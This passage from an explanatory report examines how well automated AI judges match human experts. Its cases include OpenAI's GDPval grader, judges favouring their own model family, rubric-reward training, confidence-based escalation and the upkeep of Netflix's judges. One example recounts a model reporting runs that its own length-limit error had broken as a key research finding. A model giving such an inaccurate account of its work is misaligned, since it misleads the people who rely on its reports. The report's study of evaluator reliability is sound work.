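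The condition fails when judging is much easier than doing the task, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised evaluator that predicts the model's score better than the model itself does. It also fails when a strong judge evaluates a weak model, which is common when companies deploy small models to save money. In these cases correction can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half, but it won't always.

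The condition also often fails in head-to-head comparisons, because the model's score is its win rate. Two evenly matched systems each have a win rate of 50%, and any judge better than chance has an accuracy above that. The general bound still applies, and with balanced errors a judge needs more than 85% agreement to save over half the labels.

Disagreement among experts can make that impossible. If two experts agree on a share A of pairs and the systems are evenly matched, R² cannot exceed 2A − 1, even if the evaluator predicts exactly how experts split on every pair. With 71% agreement, the largest possible saving is 42%.

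## Evaluators in use and how closely they match experts

In 2025, OpenAI found that experts agreed with one another only about 71% of the time on GDPval, a test of how well AI models do tasks from 44 occupations. OpenAI also built an automated evaluator to stand in for the experts.

### OpenAI's grader for professional work

For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals with an average of 14 years' experience and had them turn pieces of their own work into tasks. The 220 tasks that OpenAI released would each take a professional nine and a half hours on average. The finished work is usually files, such as spreadsheets, slide decks or design drawings.

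Other professionals from the same occupation then compared the results. They saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work, then ranked the work and justified their rankings. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For every task, the researchers collected three outputs from each model and had three graders judge each output. This came to 1,980 comparisons per model, or about a year of full-time work for one person. The blinding was imperfect because the researchers removed model names from the files but did not change the writing style. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

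The automated grader, which is based on GPT-5, makes the same comparisons faster and more cheaply. To measure how well it matches the experts, the researchers turn each verdict into a number: 1 if it favours the model's work, 0 if it favours the human's, and ½ for a tie. If H is the expert's number and A is the grader's,

agreement = 1 − |H − A|.

Identical verdicts score 1 for agreement, opposite verdicts score 0, and a tie against a win scores ½. The grader's agreement with individual experts averaged 65.7%, and the experts' agreement with one another averaged 70.8%.

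Half credit for ties helps a grader that avoids decisions. A grader that called every pair a tie would score 50% plus half the percentage of pairs that experts called ties. If experts called a fifth of the pairs ties, it would score 60%, not far below the real grader. The five-point gap between the real grader and the experts also understates how far the grader falls short, because a perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match individual experts more often than they match one another.

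Both figures leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not mark reliably. Some needed internet access, which the grader lacked, and three needed programming languages other than Python. The grader also handled sounds other than speech poorly and displayed some documents in the wrong fonts.

Patwardhan and colleagues do not disclose how they trained the grader or how many expert comparisons they used. They also do not say whether the 65.7% agreement was measured on tasks kept out of training. If it wasn't, agreement on new tasks could be lower. GDPval therefore provides a useful human benchmark but no evidence about how much data such a grader needs. OpenAI released the grader as an experimental public service but still recommended comparison by human experts.

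### Judges that favour their own work

The grader matched experts less well on the work of strong OpenAI models. This is partly because good work is harder to tell from a professional's, and the experts also agreed with one another less on stronger models. But difficulty alone does not explain why the grader came closest to the human benchmark on other companies' models. Patwardhan and colleagues point to earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. This weakness matters because a developer would most like to use such a grader on its own newest models.

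Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports a study by Jinming Yang and colleagues of 20 models, in which greater capability did not reduce judges' self-preference and sometimes made it worse.

Self-preference can arise simply because a model that overlooks a mistake while doing a task will probably overlook it again while judging the result. Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on tasks that its own staff do. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a round in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on answer length. As a result, 22% of the runs produced no answer, and the model reported these failures as a key finding about the systems it was testing. A judge that overlooked the same mistake would give credit for that finding. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round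 none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, so newer models still make mistakes that a judge could overlook.

Even a modest bias in the judge can determine which system appears better. Suppose two systems are equally good and the judge adds 0.5 to the score of the one from its own family. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the judge then prefers that system 62% of the time. Over 1,000 comparisons, this looks like a clear difference in quality, and collecting more verdicts from the same judge makes the wrong conclusion look more certain.

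The obvious precaution is to use a judge from a different model family. King and Worthington (2026) did this in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, which compared AI and human reviews of 124 academic papers. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the AI reviews, well-paid experts wrote the human ones, and GPT-5.5 judged which was better. The judge first used the paper alone to select the topics a review should cover, so that figures, for example, would not count if the paper had none. It then compared the two reviews on those topics, and the AI reviews won on every criterion.

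A judge from another model family can still prefer AI writing in general. King and Worthington therefore rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test whether style explained the result, and checked the reviews' claims against the papers. The human reviews contained incorrect claims about three times as often as the AI reviews. Former editors of major journals also judged a sample of the pairs and preferred the AI reviews. Their verdicts are the most valuable check because they don't depend on any model's preferences.

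A developer can measure a judge's self-preference by having experts label some of the pairs it judged that include a response from its own model family. If the judge prefers the family's response in 60% of these pairs and the experts prefer it in 50%, the judge overstates the family's win rate by 10 points. When the judge and the experts disagree on 30% of pairs, an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference requires about 230 independent pairs.

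### Training against a copy of the same model

Self-preference matters less when all the outputs come from one model. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to write research plans and used a frozen copy of the same model as the grader.

Another language model had extracted research goals from published papers, each with ten requirements that a good plan should meet. The model in training received only the goal, while the grader also received the requirements. This made grading easier than planning, so a model could usefully grade plans that it could not have written. A requirement counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also broke none of seven general guidelines, such as to be specific and to have no overlooked flaws. A plan that met seven of the ten requirements scored 0.7.

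The training method compares several plans for the same goal and rewards those that score above the group's average. If the grader gives every plan an extra 0.1 for its style, the average also rises by 0.1 and the rewards stay the same. Such a bonus would distort a comparison with another company's model. To compare models, Goel and colleagues used a jury of several leading models.

Errors that differ from plan to plan do not cancel out. In early experiments the plans became much longer, because a long plan is more likely to touch on every requirement and language models tend to favour longer text. The researchers then let the model reason at any length but strictly limited the length of the final plan.

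Machine learning specialists spent 225 hours checking the results. They preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the research goals. This is good evidence that the grader pushed the model in the right direction, especially since the training used no expert preferences. It does not show how often the grader is right about a single plan, because errors on individual plans can average out over thousands of updates. The specialists also approved 84% of the rubric requirements, which means that one or two of the ten requirements in a typical rubric rewarded something they did not consider necessary.

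For medicine and other sciences, the only evidence is the judgments of the jury of models, which showed relative improvements of 12% to 22%. The jury used the same kind of rubric as the training, so some of the improvement could reflect skill at satisfying rubrics. A small panel of doctors comparing plans would have been more convincing than a larger jury of models.

### Leaving the doubtful cases to experts

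An evaluator that is unreliable on average may still be reliable on an identifiable subset of cases. Escalation uses the evaluator's judgments where its confidence is high and sends the remaining cases to a stronger judge or to experts.

Wizard, which makes an AI shopping assistant, checks product recommendations with a judge that escalates uncertain cases to people. The judge splits a request into requirements such as "waterproof" and "under $150" and checks each separately. *Structure, Uncertainty, and the Flywheel* (Shivaram and Kale, 2026) reports that this process catches as many as 69% of the AI's mistakes while people review 25% of cases.

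Reviewing a random quarter of the cases would catch only 25% of the mistakes, so the judge's uncertainty does help find them. But many mistakes can remain. If the judge is wrong in 200 of 1,000 cases and people find 138 of those mistakes by reviewing 250 cases, 62 mistakes remain among the 750 unreviewed cases, an error rate of about 8%. "Up to 69%" is the company's best figure, so the usual result is presumably worse.

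A developer can set the confidence threshold by trial and error, but Jung, Brahman and Choi showed in *Trust or Escalate* (2024) how to set it with a guarantee. Suppose the developer wants the evaluator to agree with people on at least 85% of the pairs it decides, and accepts a 5% risk of missing that target. The method works as follows:

1. Experts judge a random sample of pairs, and the evaluator gives a verdict and a confidence for each.
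2. The developer starts with a high confidence threshold and counts how often the evaluator disagrees with the experts on the pairs above it.
3. From that count, the developer calculates an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, one that holds with 95% confidence.
4. If the limit is at most 15%, the developer lowers the threshold slightly and repeats the calculation. At the first failure the process stops, and the last threshold that passed becomes the final one.

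The thresholds are tested in an order fixed in advance, and the search ends at the first failure. Testing several thresholds this way doesn't raise the risk that a threshold passes by chance, as trying many and keeping the best normally would.

The first threshold must leave at least 19 pairs, because even perfect agreement on 18 is compatible with a disagreement rate above 15%. If the evaluator agrees with experts on 90% of its confident pairs, it needs about 150 of them to pass the 85% target. If 60% of all pairs are confident, experts have to judge about 250 pairs in total, which is manageable.

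The guarantee applies to new pairs drawn from the same source as the sample, so a new AI system or type of task requires a new sample. The guarantee also holds only on average. An evaluator could meet an 85% target by agreeing with experts on 95% of finance pairs and 65% of law pairs, if it decided twice as many finance pairs. When experts often disagree, the evaluator may be able to decide few pairs, because it can't reach 85% agreement with single experts unless, on average, at least 85% of experts would make the same choice on the pairs it decides. With panels like GDPval's, this could leave a large share of pairs undecided.

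Escalation can have more than two levels. If a cheap judge decides 60% of the pairs and a stronger one decides 60% of the remainder, experts have to judge only 16%. For one model in GDPval, that would reduce the number of expert comparisons from 1,980 to about 317. Each level needs its own threshold, tested on the kind of pairs that reach it, because a judge that does well on ordinary pairs may do badly on those a cheaper judge could not decide.

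If experts see only the uncertain cases, nobody will notice when the evaluator starts making confident mistakes. The developer should also send experts a small random sample of the confident cases.

### Upkeep at Netflix

Two automated judges at Netflix show how much human work remains after a judge goes into use. The first scores synopses of films and series. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Evaluating Netflix Show Synopses with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the company's writers first learned to apply the criteria in the same way over eight rounds of about 50 synopses each. Several writers then scored each synopsis in a reference set of about 600. A language model combined their scores into a final label, and the writers reviewed the cases where they had disagreed substantially.

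According to a summary on daily.dev, the judge agrees with expert writers more than 85% of the time. Members were also more likely to start watching titles whose synopses scored well, and less likely to abandon them. The 85% figure may be somewhat too high, because a language model helped decide the labels and could have moved them towards the verdicts another language model would reach. The link with viewing does not have that problem, but it may arise because popular titles get better synopses.

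The second judge checks the short messages that explain why Netflix recommends a title, such as a comparison with something the member has already watched. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how it was built and maintained. Netflix's writing experts defined the criteria, and trained raters applied them. The judge started from about 900 explanations that people had marked "pass" or "fail", with a written reason for every fail. These labels judge single texts rather than compare pairs, but maintaining the judge would work in much the same way with comparisons.

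The researchers tuned a separate rubric for each of three criteria and kept the judge's weights unchanged. In each round, a language model rewrote the rubric after reading the judge's mistakes and cases where the judge had correctly rejected an explanation but given the wrong reason. The reasons matter because the system that writes the explanations uses them to revise its drafts. A second model compared the judge's reasons with the raters', and its comparisons matched people's 98.6% of the time on 300 examples.

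Tuning on reasons as well as verdicts helped where the original rubric had room to improve. On one criterion, tuning on verdicts alone barely helped, while adding the reasons made the judge better at catching bad explanations. On another, the original rubric was already good enough that the two methods did equally well. On the third, the judge caught more bad explanations but also rejected more good ones. Netflix accepted this because it considers showing a bad explanation worse than showing none.

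In use, the judge can send a draft back up to three times, and the system drops an explanation that still fails. More than 75% of explanations eventually passed. Repeated attempts give bad drafts more chances to pass, which is a mild form of optimising against the evaluator. If the judge wrongly passes 10% of bad drafts and the writer produces four bad drafts for a title, there is a 34% chance that one of them will pass, assuming independent errors.

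Netflix can detect such errors because people keep checking the judge's work. During the tests, raters scored about 300 explanations a week. The sample included explanations that passed at once, explanations that passed after revision and explanations that the system dropped, and it favoured new titles, where the judge was most likely to go wrong. At least three people scored each explanation, and their majority verdict counted as the truth. Netflix then compared the judge with the individual raters. For each measure, such as the share of bad explanations caught, the judge had to satisfy

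judge's score ≥ raters' average − 2 × raters' standard deviation.

If three raters catch 92%, 88% and 84% of the bad explanations, their average is 88% and their standard deviation is 4 points, so the judge has to catch at least 80%, two standard deviations below the average. This rule lowers the minimum in difficult weeks, when people disagree more, but it also lowers it when raters are careless. If the three raters catch 98%, 88% and 78%, the average is the same but the judge now passes with 68%. Adding a fixed minimum would prevent this.

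A weekly sample is also too small to reveal a slow decline. If 60 of the 300 explanations are bad and the judge catches 85% of them, the 95% interval for that rate extends about 9 points either way. Pooling four weeks of samples would halve the interval's width.

During a five-week test with tens of millions of members, the judge stayed within the limits in every weekly sample, so Netflix never had to retune it. Five weeks is too short to show much about how the judge would perform over a year, and the automatic retuning has not yet been used in practice. People scored about 1,500 explanations during the test, more than the 900 needed to build the judge, so a labelling budget needs to cover maintenance as well as development.

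Reading the explanations also revealed problems that the measures missed. Some comparisons between stand-up specials looked reasonable but ignored the performers' very different cultural contexts. Other explanations met every criterion and were still confusing. When such a problem recurred, the experts changed the guidelines for both the raters and the judge. Agreement figures would not have revealed these cases, because a judge can agree perfectly with raters who are applying an incomplete standard.

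In the five-week test, members who saw explanations watched slightly more titles that were new to them and found something to play slightly more often (relative increases of 0.2% and 0.3%). The test compared showing explanations with showing none, so it shows that the explanations were useful but not that the judge made them better. To measure the judge's contribution, Netflix would have had to show some members explanations that no judge had checked. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* adds that a judge's score is only a substitute for the outcome a company cares about, and that the connection between the two can weaken over time.

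### Why the percentages are hard to compare

Agreement with people is not a fair way to rank these evaluators, because their tasks differ. Agreement is 85% for Netflix's synopsis judge and 65.7% for OpenAI's GDPval grader, but deciding whether a synopsis meets a criterion is a much smaller task than comparing a model's work with a professional's on a job that would take the professional more than nine hours. The evaluator of research reports described earlier has almost the same figures as the GDPval grader (65.7% and 71.4%), but they come from other tasks and another panel, so they do not show that the two evaluators are equally good.

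How ties are counted can change an agreement figure even more than the evaluator's quality does. Suppose an expert and an evaluator judge the same 100 pairs. They pick the same winner on 50 and opposite winners on 18. Only the evaluator calls a tie on 12 pairs, only the expert does on 16, and both do on 4.

| Treatment of ties | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Verdicts must match exactly | 54% |
| Leave out the expert's ties, count the evaluator's as errors | 62.5% |
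| Half credit for a tie against a win, as in GDPval | 68% |
| Leave out every pair that either called a tie | 73.5% |

How often a judge is right to reject an explanation also depends on how common bad explanations are. Just over half of the explanations in Netflix's original set were bad, because the researchers wanted enough examples of failure, but bad explanations are much rarer in practice. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict on 90% of bad explanations and 90% of good ones. Its accuracy is 90% whatever the mix. In a set where 54% of explanations are bad, 91% of those it rejects are bad. If only 5% of the set is bad, that figure falls to 32%.

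Kong and colleagues report how much tuning improved the judge but not how often it agrees with people, and they keep the criteria confidential. Companies have understandable reasons to withhold these details, but without them nobody else can judge how good the evaluator is. Developers would help readers most by publishing a count of every combination of verdicts, both between the evaluator and the experts and between one expert and another. Readers could then apply the same tie rule to every evaluator and see how much of its agreement comes from easy cases.
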